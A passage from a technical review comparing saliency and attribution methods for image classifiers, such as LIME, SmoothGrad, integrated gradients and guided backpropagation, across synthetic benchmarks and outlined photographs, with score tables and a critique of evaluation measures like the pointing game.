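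Worst cases might be rare in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 examples. They used five methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes beat integrated gradients and SHAP. On images, all five were close to random guessing. These tests changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range in the main results, so they don't show that the methods fail to find whole regions. When a precise question matters, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input many times and checking the outputs directly.

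Other impossibility results start from different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can succeed. LIME's superpixels are also groups, but quickshift isn't guaranteed to find the right ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single explanation reveals nothing tangible about a classifier unless one can also assume that the classifier is simple or the explanation is locally stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually strongly correlated, which is a reason for caution about the exact order of pixels in any map.

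### Predictions for the tests

LIME and integrated gradients should pick out similar regions if they use the same reference image, the experimenter sums the integrated gradients over LIME's superpixels, and the superpixels contribute to the output roughly independently. Many comparisons use average colors as the reference for LIME and black for integrated gradients, and in those cases the theory gives no reason to expect agreement. For the plain gradient to agree with them, the output must also change at a steady rate between the reference and the image, and the experimenter must multiply the gradient by the change in each pixel.

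SmoothGrad should add nothing when the gradient is constant within reach of the noise. It can help when the gradient fluctuates at a smaller scale than the noise, and any improvement then comes from the averaging. The source of an improvement is harder to identify with integrated gradients. If the output changes at a steady rate along the path, they equal the plain gradient times xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and any advantage over the plain gradient comes from the multiplication. A fair test of path averaging therefore compares integrated gradients with that product as well as with the plain gradient. The plain gradient already gives the effect of very small changes to a pixel, and a longer path can only make that answer worse.

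Guided backpropagation should score well against object outlines when the objects have crisp edges and plain backgrounds, even if the classifier is using something else. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it should give nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog", so at least one of the maps will score badly against the outline of the animal it is meant to show.

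## Tests on images whose relevant region is known by construction

Nobody knows exactly what a classifier used in an ordinary photograph, so several research groups have built images in which they chose what separates the classes. For example, if researchers train a classifier to tell a circle from a square on a gray background, they know the background is useless for the task and can count any highlight there as an error.

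### What makes the answer reliable

Such a test needs an accurate classifier, since the output of an inaccurate one may depend on anything. The classes must also differ only in the intended feature. For example, if the task is to tell circles from squares and the circles are brighter, a classifier can succeed by measuring brightness anywhere in the picture.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) checked both conditions in *FunnyBirds*. They rendered 50 species of cartoon bird, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and scattered random objects in the background. Their three networks labeled 98 to 100% of the test birds correctly. Deleting a background object almost never lowered the score of the correct species by 5% or more, and the species could only be guessed at random from an image of a bird with none of the five parts.

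Even then, the classifier may use only part of the relevant region, such as one corner of a square. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) therefore prefer measures that penalize highlights outside the mask more than gaps inside it. In two of their tasks, each image has either a T-shaped figure near the top left or an L-shaped one near the bottom right. The absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L, so the mask covers both positions even though only one contains a figure.

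CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, uses networks that answer questions about pictures of objects. According to Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, each question depends on only one object, and a map counts as correct if it highlights that object. They criticise this approach because a mask of that object records where the relevant pixels are but not how much each one matters.

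### Shapes on textured backgrounds

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran the broadest comparison relevant here, testing 13 methods that included LIME, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They computed the label from visual features, such as how often a shape appears, so that the mask could give each shape's importance as well as its position. They placed the shapes on black and white stripes, on a single wood texture, and on 5,640 different textures, and trained one convolutional network for each kind of background. Each network reached nearly perfect accuracy.

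They compared the map with the mask in two ways. The earth mover's distance treats both as heaps of sand and measures the work needed to turn one into the other, so a perfect match scores 0. The similarity score scales the map and the mask so that each sums to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Distance: stripes | Distance: wood | Distance: many textures | Similarity: stripes | Similarity: wood | Similarity: many textures |
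|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.245 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.144 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.322 | 0.249 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.313 | 0.256 | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

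Grad-CAM, a class-activation method, makes a coarse map from the activity of the last convolutional layer and enlarges it to the size of the image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that methods which send the output back to the pixels are more faithful than class-activation methods and methods that hide parts of the image, but also noisier. The noise lowers the similarity scores. Even at the best score, 0.245, about three quarters of the map's weight would have to move to match the mask. The distances are still small because the distance measure is less sensitive to faint scores scattered over the background.

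Integrated gradients did slightly better than the plain gradient in five of the six columns and tied in the other, but this is weak evidence that it is the better method. On the many textures, the similarity scores differ by 0.025, while their standard deviations across images are 0.056 for the plain gradient and 0.085 for integrated gradients. Each background also had only one network, so another training run might have given a different order.

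SmoothGrad did far worse than the plain gradient it is meant to improve, with distances roughly four to eight times as large. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that the added noise produced images unlike those the network was trained on. The problem may be the amount of noise. They ran every method with its default settings, using either the inventors' code or Captum, a library of attribution methods. Captum's default noise has a standard deviation of 1, which is the whole brightness range of an image scaled from 0 to 1 and five to ten times the level SmoothGrad's inventors recommend. If their SmoothGrad came from Captum, the result is weak evidence of how the method performs at the recommended level.

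### LIME with and without suitable segments

LIME ranked eleventh or twelfth of the 13 methods by distance, and twelfth or last by similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give two reasons why methods that hide parts of the image did badly. One is that these methods show how changing the input affects the output, while an explanation should show what made the input produce that output. But this objection applies equally to the plain gradient, which they rank near the top even though it measures only the effect of small changes.

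Their other reason is that hiding a region creates an image unlike the training data, to which the network may respond oddly. Some evidence for this comes from RISE, which hides random regions and scores each pixel by the output when it is visible. Its distance was 0.913 on stripes and 0.823 on wood, but fell to 0.302 on the many textures, where the network had to handle much more variety. LIME's distance didn't fall similarly, so something else probably worsened its results too. The settings are a likely cause, since Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that hiding methods need extensive tuning on such images. With the original package's default hiding color, for example, LIME would miss any uniformly colored shape that fills a segment.

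The settings matter even more in Clark and colleagues' test. LIME often failed to produce sensible maps for their 64-by-64-pixel images, whichever type of classifier it explained. It did better on an earlier version with 8-by-8-pixel images, and they suggest that the scale of the image is the problem. However, they used Captum's defaults. Captum's LIME treats every pixel of a gray image as a separate segment unless the user supplies a segmentation, and it fits the linear model to only a few dozen altered copies. It therefore had to estimate 4,096 coefficients from a few dozen outputs on the larger images, compared with 64 coefficients on the smaller ones. Because the test used LIME without superpixels, it doesn't show how well LIME works with them.

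FunnyBirds gives LIME a much better result. To measure which parts of a bird matter to a network, Hesse and colleagues removed one part at a time from the 3D scene, rendered the bird again and recorded how much the score fell. They had also removed random parts from half of the training images and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. Each test therefore compares two images of a kind the network was trained on, which avoids the main weakness of tests that paint over pixels.

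The tests used 500 images and three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16). The methods included LIME, integrated gradients and input×gradient, which multiplies the plain gradient by the pixel values. The tests did not include the plain gradient alone, guided backpropagation or SmoothGrad. Each cell below has one number per network, in the order listed above.

| Test | Integrated gradients | Input×gradient | LIME |
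|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain | 0.92, 0.94, 0.86 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.88, 0.94, 0.96 |
| Prediction changes when the marked parts are gone | 0.92, 0.88, 0.85 | 0.69, 0.53, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.96 |
| Irrelevant parts and objects stay unmarked | 0.97, 0.81, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.54, 0.43 | 0.92, 0.78, 0.85 |
| Rank correlation between a part's score and the effect of removing it | 0.34, 0.18, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.02 | not defined |
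| Maps for two species each favor that species' own parts | 0.92, 0.98, 0.91 | 0.69, 0.80, 0.67 | not defined |

(The rank correlations are converted from a scale on which 0.5 means no correlation.)

LIME is about as good as integrated gradients at finding the parts that matter, and on the vision transformer it does better on the first two tests. This is hard to see in the published summary because Hesse and colleagues give LIME zeros on the last two tests. They treat a LIME map as a set of marked and unmarked pixels, which leaves those tests undefined. LIME's overall score is therefore about 0.3, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for integrated gradients. They conclude that LIME can't communicate how important each region is, but LIME fits a coefficient for every superpixel, and they could have added these up over the bird's parts as they did with pixel scores.

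### What the path average adds

If the reference image is zero everywhere, integrated gradients and input×gradient both multiply gradients by the pixel values, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of averaging the gradients along the path.

In FunnyBirds, this effect is large. The networks kept their prediction in 86 to 94% of cases when only the parts marked by integrated gradients remained, and in 59 to 71% when only those marked by input×gradient remained. These percentages changed by at most 12 points when Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gap. Input×gradient was also almost useless for ranking the parts, with correlations of 0.10 or less.

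Integrated gradients did not rank the parts well either. Their correlation of 0.18 to 0.34 means that they often put the parts in the wrong order. The test itself may partly explain the low correlation. If either of two parts is enough to identify a species, removing just one barely changes the network's output, so both count as unimportant even though the network uses them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring one part at a time assumes that the parts act separately.

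Replacing the integrated gradients scores with their absolute values helped slightly in finding all the relevant parts, but the ability to tell two species apart fell from 0.92 to 0.84 on VGG16, from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. The negative scores evidently help to show which parts count against a species.

The gain from integrated gradients was much smaller on the textured backgrounds. The two studies used different networks and treated the maps differently. Hesse and colleagues add up the scores over a whole wing or tail, so positive and negative noise within a part cancels, while Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compare maps and masks pixel by pixel.

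### Edges, guided backpropagation and the whole object

Guided backpropagation had the lowest distance on all three textured backgrounds, tying on the wood texture with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the score among the pixels by fixed rules for each layer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the analysis by Nie and colleagues. If a network's filters have learned not to respond to textures, its guided map can leave out the background and keep the shapes. The images also contain nothing from other classes, so a method that can't distinguish classes is not at a disadvantage.

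Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, got a different ranking. They drew nine types of cells, with bars, colored borders or tails, and placed them on three kinds of background. A tenth class had no cell. AlexNet, VGG and ResNet34 reached 95 to 99% accuracy. They tested eight explanation methods, including the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, but left out LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which they considered too inefficient with ResNet.

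The plain gradient on AlexNet had the highest average recall, the fraction of the mask that a map covers. Its halo around the cell covered more of the mask but also more of the background, while many of the other methods marked little more than edges. Much of this result is due to the mask, which includes the whole body of the cell as well as the feature that distinguishes its type. The classifier may not need the body. Tjoa and Guan concede that their masks are subject to human judgment. They also summed the scores of the three color channels, which lets positive and negative values cancel. The plain gradient maps lost nothing this way because they were positive in every channel.

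A map full of edges might score high without using the classifier, so Clark and colleagues include four baselines that ignore it. Two are standard edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters, which compute brightness differences between neighboring pixels. The other two are random scores and the image itself with its negative values set to zero. An attribution method should beat all four to justify its computing time.

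Clark and colleagues compared 16 methods, including LIME, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, but not SmoothGrad. The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes, the figures from the game Tetris. In two tasks the figures have fixed positions. They are added to the background in one and multiplied with it in the other. In a third task, their position and rotation vary between images. In the fourth, every image contains both figures, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign, meaning that both were added to the background or both were subtracted from it. The classifiers were a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. Each combination of task and background had 40,000 images.

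Many methods did not clearly beat the baselines. On blurred backgrounds, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the methods in two of the four tasks, those with moving figures and with both figures. It did so even though the earth mover's distance gives a low score to a map that shows only a figure's outline. No method was best in every test, and two networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps of the same image.

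The blurred backgrounds make the figures easy for an edge detector to find. Clark and colleagues blurred the noise with a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the figures with one of 1.5, so the figures have the only sharp edges in the picture. They also warn that the figures in the moving task stand out more than most objects do in real images. An edge detector would do worse on a photograph of a forest. Still, the result means that a good localization score alone is no evidence that a map reflects the classifier. Neither Miró-Nicolau and colleagues nor Tjoa and Guan included an edge detector in their comparisons, so it is unclear how much of guided backpropagation's success on textures a simple filter could match.

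### Suppressor variables

Most methods also did worse on blurred backgrounds than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, features that have no statistical connection with the class but still help a classifier predict it.

Two pixels are enough to show how this works. Let s be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let n be random noise that affects both pixels:

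x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the class signal and n is noise. The second pixel alone gives no information about the class, but a classifier that computes f = x₁ − x₂ uses it to remove the noise and recover s exactly. The derivatives are 1 and −1, so a plain gradient map gives both pixels the same absolute score. If s = 1 and n = 2, integrated gradients with a zero reference give 3 and −2. LIME gives the same two values if each pixel is a segment and hidden pixels become zero.

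In the blurred images, neighboring background pixels have similar values. The network can therefore use a pixel just outside a tetromino to estimate the background brightness underneath, and subtract that estimate from the pixel values inside the tetromino. In photographs, the network could use a patch of background that reveals the lighting in the same way.

Clark and colleagues count a score for such a pixel as a false positive, because they consider a feature important only if it is statistically related to the class. They argue that users expect this too. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch on a scan may well conclude that the patch is related to the disease.

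That is a good reason to read a map cautiously, but it isn't an error in the map if the question is what the classifier's output depends on. In the two-pixel example, setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 3. A method that gave x₂ a score of zero would hide this dependence and mislead someone trying to predict how the classifier behaves under new lighting. The lower scores on blurred backgrounds therefore reflect both noise in the maps and correct marking of pixels that the classifier uses. Separating the two would require altering the background pixels and measuring the output, as Hesse and colleagues did with their birds. The same uncertainty affects the Laplace filter's higher scores, because the filter never marks a smooth patch of background, whether or not the classifier relies on it.

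### Grids of photographs and spatial smoothing

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) joined four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class, they measured the share of positive attribution that fell in that class's quarter of the grid. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25. They made 2,000 maps per method on the networks VGG11 and ResNet18. The methods included the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and input×gradient, but not LIME.

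At the level of pixels, all four methods did badly. Positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the right quarter as inside it. Guided backpropagation had no advantage, which fits the prediction that its maps hardly change with the class. But the methods with true gradients didn't separate the four classes well either. When Rao and colleagues computed scores for the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, integrated gradients and input×gradient improved and localized about as well as Grad-CAM, while the plain gradient and guided backpropagation remained noisy. Scoring that layer is an easier problem because it leaves most of the network unexplained.

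In the grid test, the quarter that shows the target class may not be the only relevant one. If two quarters show different breeds of dog, the network may use the fur of one as evidence for the other, and a map that marks both dogs is then correct. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version, in which each quarter has its own classification layer and no connection to the other three. An unconnected pixel has a derivative of exactly zero, so every gradient method scores almost perfectly and the test can't rank them. The test does reveal a weakness of RISE, which gives scores to irrelevant regions that happened to share a mask with relevant ones. LIME also hides regions at random, but it fits all segments together, which should remove part of this error.

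Rao and colleagues then improved integrated gradients with little extra computation by blurring the finished map, which replaces each pixel's score with a weighted average of the scores around it. The weights follow a Gaussian whose standard deviation is a quarter of the kernel's width K. With K = 257 on VGG11, integrated gradients computed at the input pixels localized better than Grad-CAM computed at the last layer.

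Averaging neighboring scores improves the result because positive and negative noise cancels. Suppose that the scores in the right quarter alternate between 1.2 and −0.8, while those in the other three alternate between 1 and −1. The right quarter's scores are higher by 0.2, but the noise is much larger. The test counts only positive scores, so the right quarter's share is 1.2 / (1.2 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 0.29, barely above chance. Averaging each pair of neighbors leaves 0.2 in the right quarter and zero elsewhere, which raises the share to 1.

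Smoothing also makes the results of different methods more similar. For integrated gradients and last-layer Grad-CAM, Rao and colleagues ranked the grid images by how well each method localized them. Smoothing with K = 129 raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet18.

Smoothing improved input×gradient on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, a layer that shifts its inputs to center them on zero. This makes the sign of each pixel's contribution nearly random, so averaging removes the signal along with the noise. They tested a VGG11 with batch normalization, and smoothing didn't help there either. Smoothing improved integrated gradients on both networks, another advantage of averaging gradients along a path over using a single gradient.

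SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image instead of over neighboring pixels. Rao and colleagues applied it to integrated gradients with 15 copies and the best noise level they found between 1 and 30%. Spatial smoothing localized significantly better on both networks, with a fraction of the computation. This is a fairer test of SmoothGrad than the one on textured backgrounds because Rao and colleagues tuned the noise level, though they used far fewer copies than the usual 50.

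The gain from smoothing depends on the size of the target. Each quarter of the grid is 224 pixels wide, and the kernel with K = 257 has a standard deviation of about 64 pixels. A blur that wide does little harm when the target is a whole quarter, but it would spread the scores for a bird's beak over its whole head. It also spreads scores across the borders between quarters, which slightly lowered the results in the version with unconnected quarters. Positive and negative scores can cancel only if their signs are kept, and Rao and colleagues took absolute values for the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. They did not test whether a smoothed plain gradient with its signs intact would catch up.

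*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extends the earlier study to deeper and more accurate networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, and reports the same trends. It also finds that layer-wise relevance propagation can beat every other method, but only if its rules are carefully chosen to suit the network.

### Why the rankings differ

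| Study | Source of the right answer | LIME tested | Result for the gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tjoa and Guan | Drawn cells, including their bodies | No | Plain gradient has the highest recall, with many false positives |
| Rao and colleagues | Position of a photograph in a grid | No | All poor at pixel level; integrated gradients improve greatly with spatial smoothing |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Shapes on textures | Yes, near the bottom | Guided backpropagation usually first, integrated gradients slightly ahead of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad far behind |
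| Clark and colleagues | Tetrominoes on noise or photographs | Yes, often failed | No stable order; an edge detector often wins on blurred backgrounds |
| Hesse and colleagues | Effect of removing a bird's part | Yes, level with integrated gradients at finding parts | Integrated gradients well ahead of input×gradient |

Guided backpropagation does well when an image contains a single target but loses its lead when the image contains four classes. The plain gradient scores better when the mask covers a whole object and the measure rewards coverage. Integrated gradients outperform the others when the experimenter sums or averages signed scores over an area, because this reduces noise that remains in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. LIME's rank varies the most, from near the bottom to level with the best. In at least one of its two bad results, it ran without superpixels.

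The results also depend on the network being explained. In FunnyBirds, every method that Hesse and colleagues applied to both convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, scored higher overall on VGG16. Clark and colleagues found that the convolutional network gave the best maps when the figures moved, while the fully connected one did relatively better when they stayed in place.

### Whether toy results carry over to photographs

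The standard objection is that drawn cells and tetrominoes are too simple. These datasets have a few classes and one clean cue, while a network trained on ImageNet has to distinguish 1,000 classes using fur, shadows and typical surroundings. Most of the networks in these studies are also fairly small, and the newest type is the vision transformer in FunnyBirds. Clark and colleagues concede that a benchmark like theirs could lead someone to reject a method that works well in practice.

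Hesse and colleagues compare their synthetic bird images to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism in exchange for control. They argue that such tests are useful as long as explanation methods do poorly even on networks trained on simple images. They also tried textured birds in front of real photographs, but the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They recommend testing new methods on both synthetic and natural images.

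This defense is stronger for some failures than for others. If integrated gradients put the five parts of a cartoon bird in the wrong order, we have little reason to trust their exact order on a harder image. But a method can also fail because of the toy images. RISE's distance fell by almost two thirds when Miró-Nicolau and colleagues replaced one wood texture with thousands of different ones, although the shapes and the type of network stayed the same. A network that has seen only one background may respond strangely to any hidden patch, and photographs in large training sets are far more varied. Poor results for hiding methods on very uniform images are therefore weak evidence about photographs. The grid tests avoid artificial images by using ImageNet photographs and standard networks, but they don't measure whether a map marks the right pixels within a quarter.

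## Tests on photographs with outlined objects

For ordinary photographs, we don't know which regions the classifier relied on, so tests usually compare the map with an outline or box that a person has drawn around the object. A high score means that the map highlights the object, whether or not the classifier relied on it.

The main evidence comes from *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which proposes an attribution method that treats the backward pass through a network as a two-player game, and compares this method with about a dozen established ones. Vandersmissen and Oramas compared eight methods on ImageNet photographs in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (2024). In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), Cedro and Chlebus asked whether larger networks give better localized maps.

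| Study | Images | Right answer | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Playing the Network Backward* | ImageNet and Pascal VOC photographs | Outline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vandersmissen and Oramas | ImageNet photographs | Box | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedro and Chlebus | Chest X-rays, photographs of pets | Outline | Yes | No | Yes | No |

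None of the three tested guided backpropagation, so they can't show whether its good results on textured backgrounds carry over to photographs.

### Settings and scores on three networks

*Playing the Network Backward* uses three standard networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The photographs come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-level object outlines. One image from each of 50 classes was used for tuning, and another 565 images from those classes made up the test set.

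For each method with adjustable settings, every combination was tried on the 50 tuning images and ranked on three localization measures. The combination with the best total rank was then used on the test images. SmoothGrad had three options, all with 50 noisy copies and with noise of 10, 15 or 20% of the brightness range. Integrated gradients used a black reference image with 20, 50, 100 or 300 steps. The plain gradient has no adjustable settings. The new method had far more combinations, 672 on the vision transformer, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the older methods.

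LIME had one fixed configuration, with 80 superpixels from SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar color, and the package's default settings for everything else. KernelSHAP also used 80 SLIC superpixels. Like LIME, it hides superpixels and fits a weighted linear model, but it chooses the weights so that the model's coefficients approximate Shapley values, the shares that a rule from game theory assigns when dividing a payoff among players.

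The three measures are the share of attribution inside the outline, the pointing game, and the fraction of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the outline. All three use absolute values, so they treat a region that counts strongly against the class the same as one that counts equally strongly for it.

| Network | Method | Share inside outline | Pointing game | Top-1,000 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
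| VGG-16 | Plain gradient | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.688 |
| VGG-16 | SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.782 | 0.723 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.603 | 0.972 | 0.814 |
| VGG-16 | KernelSHAP | 0.559 | 0.954 | 0.820 |
| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | 0.481 | 0.556 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 0.549 | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 0.635 | 0.600 |
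| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.553 | 0.926 | 0.716 |
| ResNet-50 | KernelSHAP | 0.558 | 0.965 | 0.818 |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 0.386 |
| ViT-B/16 | SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 0.675 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated gradients | 0.458 | 0.513 | 0.498 |
| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 0.535 | 0.897 | 0.686 |
| ViT-B/16 | KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 0.823 |

(The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.02 either side for the share and up to about 0.04 for the pointing game.)

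On ResNet-50, LIME's highest-scoring region touches the object in 92.6% of the photographs. The highest-scoring pixel falls on the object in 78.9% of them for SmoothGrad, 63.5% for integrated gradients and 55.6% for the plain gradient. Much of LIME's large lead over these gradient methods comes from the rule for ties.

### Why superpixel maps gain in the pointing game

LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so a whole region shares the highest score. On ResNet-50, the median size of that region is 1,058 pixels, about 2% of the picture. In a gradient map, usually only one pixel has the highest score. Quantus, the software library that computed the test scores, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies inside the outline. A superpixel that is mostly sofa therefore counts as a hit if it includes a few pixels of the dog.

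*Playing the Network Backward* also reports two versions of the test that treat the maps more equally. In the first, a single pixel is drawn at random from the tied region. If M is the region and G the outlined object, the expected score for an image is

|M ∩ G| / |M|

which is the fraction of the top region that lies on the object. In the second, every map is averaged over cells of 16 by 16 pixels, and the test uses the highest-scoring cell.

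| Method | One pixel: VGG-16 | One pixel: ResNet-50 | One pixel: ViT-B/16 | Cells: VGG-16 | Cells: ResNet-50 | Cells: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.738 | 0.556 | 0.361 | 0.812 | 0.630 | 0.382 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.706 | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.770 | 0.635 | 0.513 | 0.860 | 0.743 | 0.543 |
| LIME | 0.826 | 0.729 | 0.693 | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.786 |
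| KernelSHAP | 0.826 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.894 | 0.912 | 0.903 |

With a single pixel, LIME's score on ResNet-50 drops from 0.926 to 0.729, below SmoothGrad's. LIME also loses its lead on ViT-B/16, although the remaining difference of 0.013 is too small to matter. On VGG-16, LIME stays ahead. With equal cells, SmoothGrad scores higher than LIME on all three networks, though on VGG-16 the difference is only about nine of the 565 photographs.

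LIME still does much better than the plain gradient on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 in both versions of the pointing game. Its top region is usually in the right place. On ResNet-50, an average of 73% of that region lies on the object. The original pointing game makes LIME look much more precise than it is.

For the superpixel methods, the top-1,000 overlap is nearly the same test as the single-pixel score. LIME's top superpixel usually contains more than 1,000 pixels, so the overlap mostly measures how much of that superpixel lies inside the outline. LIME's overlaps of 0.814, 0.716 and 0.686 are all within about 0.013 of its single-pixel scores, so the two measures are not independent evidence for LIME.

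KernelSHAP's top region is much better than LIME's on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Both methods use the same segmentation algorithm with the same requested number of superpixels, so the difference must come from other settings. KernelSHAP weights the altered copies differently, uses roughly twice as many of them, and fills hidden superpixels with the average color of the whole image. LIME's default is to fill each hidden superpixel with its own average color, which can make an important region look irrelevant, as the four-pixel example showed. That could explain part of the gap, but the researchers did not vary these settings one at a time.

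### The share of attribution inside the outline

The gaps are much smaller when the test uses the whole map. LIME's lead over the plain gradient on ResNet-50 is 0.370 in the pointing game but 0.072 in the share of attribution. On ViT-B/16 it falls from 0.536 to 0.124, and on VGG-16 from 0.234 to 0.081. LIME and SmoothGrad are nearly equal on ResNet-50, at 0.553 and 0.549.

A map can pass the pointing game with one good region and still spread most of its attribution elsewhere. Suppose a picture has 80 superpixels of equal size, 24 of which cover the object. One superpixel on the object has a coefficient of 0.2, while the other 79 have coefficients of 0.02 or −0.02 from sampling noise. The map scores a hit, but its share inside the outline is

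(0.2 + 23 × 0.02) / (0.2 + 79 × 0.02) = 0.37

compared with 0.30 for a uniform map. The many weak scores together outweigh the strong one. Gradient maps have the same problem with thousands of faintly marked pixels.

This measure penalizes LIME for weak scores that users mostly don't see, because the default display shows only five superpixels. The pointing game is closer to what users see, but it checks only the first superpixel. Testing all five displayed superpixels would be more informative than either measure.

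Some methods outside this comparison have a higher share. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation that amplifies positive weights reaches 0.711 on ResNet-50 and 0.644 on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM reaches 0.664 on ResNet-50. The new game-based method has the highest share on all three networks, at 0.685 to 0.719. LIME has the best pointing-game score on VGG-16, but it does not rank first on any measure for the other two networks.

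### Where SmoothGrad and integrated gradients beat the plain gradient

SmoothGrad scores higher than the plain gradient on every network and every measure. The gain is large on ViT-B/16, where the pointing-game score nearly doubles, and on ResNet-50, where it rises from 0.556 to 0.789. On VGG-16 the gains are small, between 0.011 and 0.044, and the confidence intervals overlap.

This is the opposite of the result on textured backgrounds, where SmoothGrad did far worse than the plain gradient in the test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. Here, the noise stayed within the recommended 10 to 20% of the brightness range. Tuning within that range seems to matter little, since reducing the noise from 15% to 10% on ResNet-50 lowers the pointing-game score only from 0.789 to 0.773. The earlier failure therefore probably came more from the amount of noise, or from networks trained on very uniform images,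 than from SmoothGrad itself.

The plain gradient scores so low on ViT-B/16 that its maps may contain almost no information about where the object is. A random map would score about the average fraction of the picture that the outlines cover on all three measures. The plain gradient's scores of 0.411, 0.361 and 0.386 would fit this if the outlines covered about two fifths of the picture. This is a guess, because the published tables have no row for a random map. Averaging the map over cells hardly helps, which also suggests that the problem is more than a few stray pixels.

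That result doesn't settle whether spatial smoothing could make the plain gradient useful, because the map here consists of absolute values, so positive and negative noise can't cancel. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image before taking absolute values, so fluctuations can cancel. On ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad took 1.12 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.02 seconds for the plain gradient and 6.71 seconds for KernelSHAP.

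Integrated gradients also beat the plain gradient on all nine scores, but usually by less than SmoothGrad does. Their clearest gain is in the pointing game on ViT-B/16, from 0.361 to 0.513. On ResNet-50 the gains are 0.079 in the pointing game and about 0.03 on the other two measures. On VGG-16 the gains are between 0.018 and 0.032, though integrated gradients have a slightly higher share than SmoothGrad.

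These comparisons can't show how much of the gain comes from averaging along the path, because the test did not include the plain gradient multiplied by the difference between the image and the reference. The number of steps is less likely to explain the gain, since tuning resulted in 100 steps on two networks and only 20 on VGG-16.

The advantage over the plain gradient almost disappears on a second set of photographs. *Playing the Network Backward* repeats the test for ViT-B/16 on Pascal VOC 2012, with 2,743 pairs of an image and a class outlined in it. The researchers chose new settings for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients using separate VOC images.

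| Method | Share inside outline | Pointing game | Top-1,000 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.295 | 0.360 | 0.355 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.344 | 0.557 | 0.511 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.388 | 0.358 |

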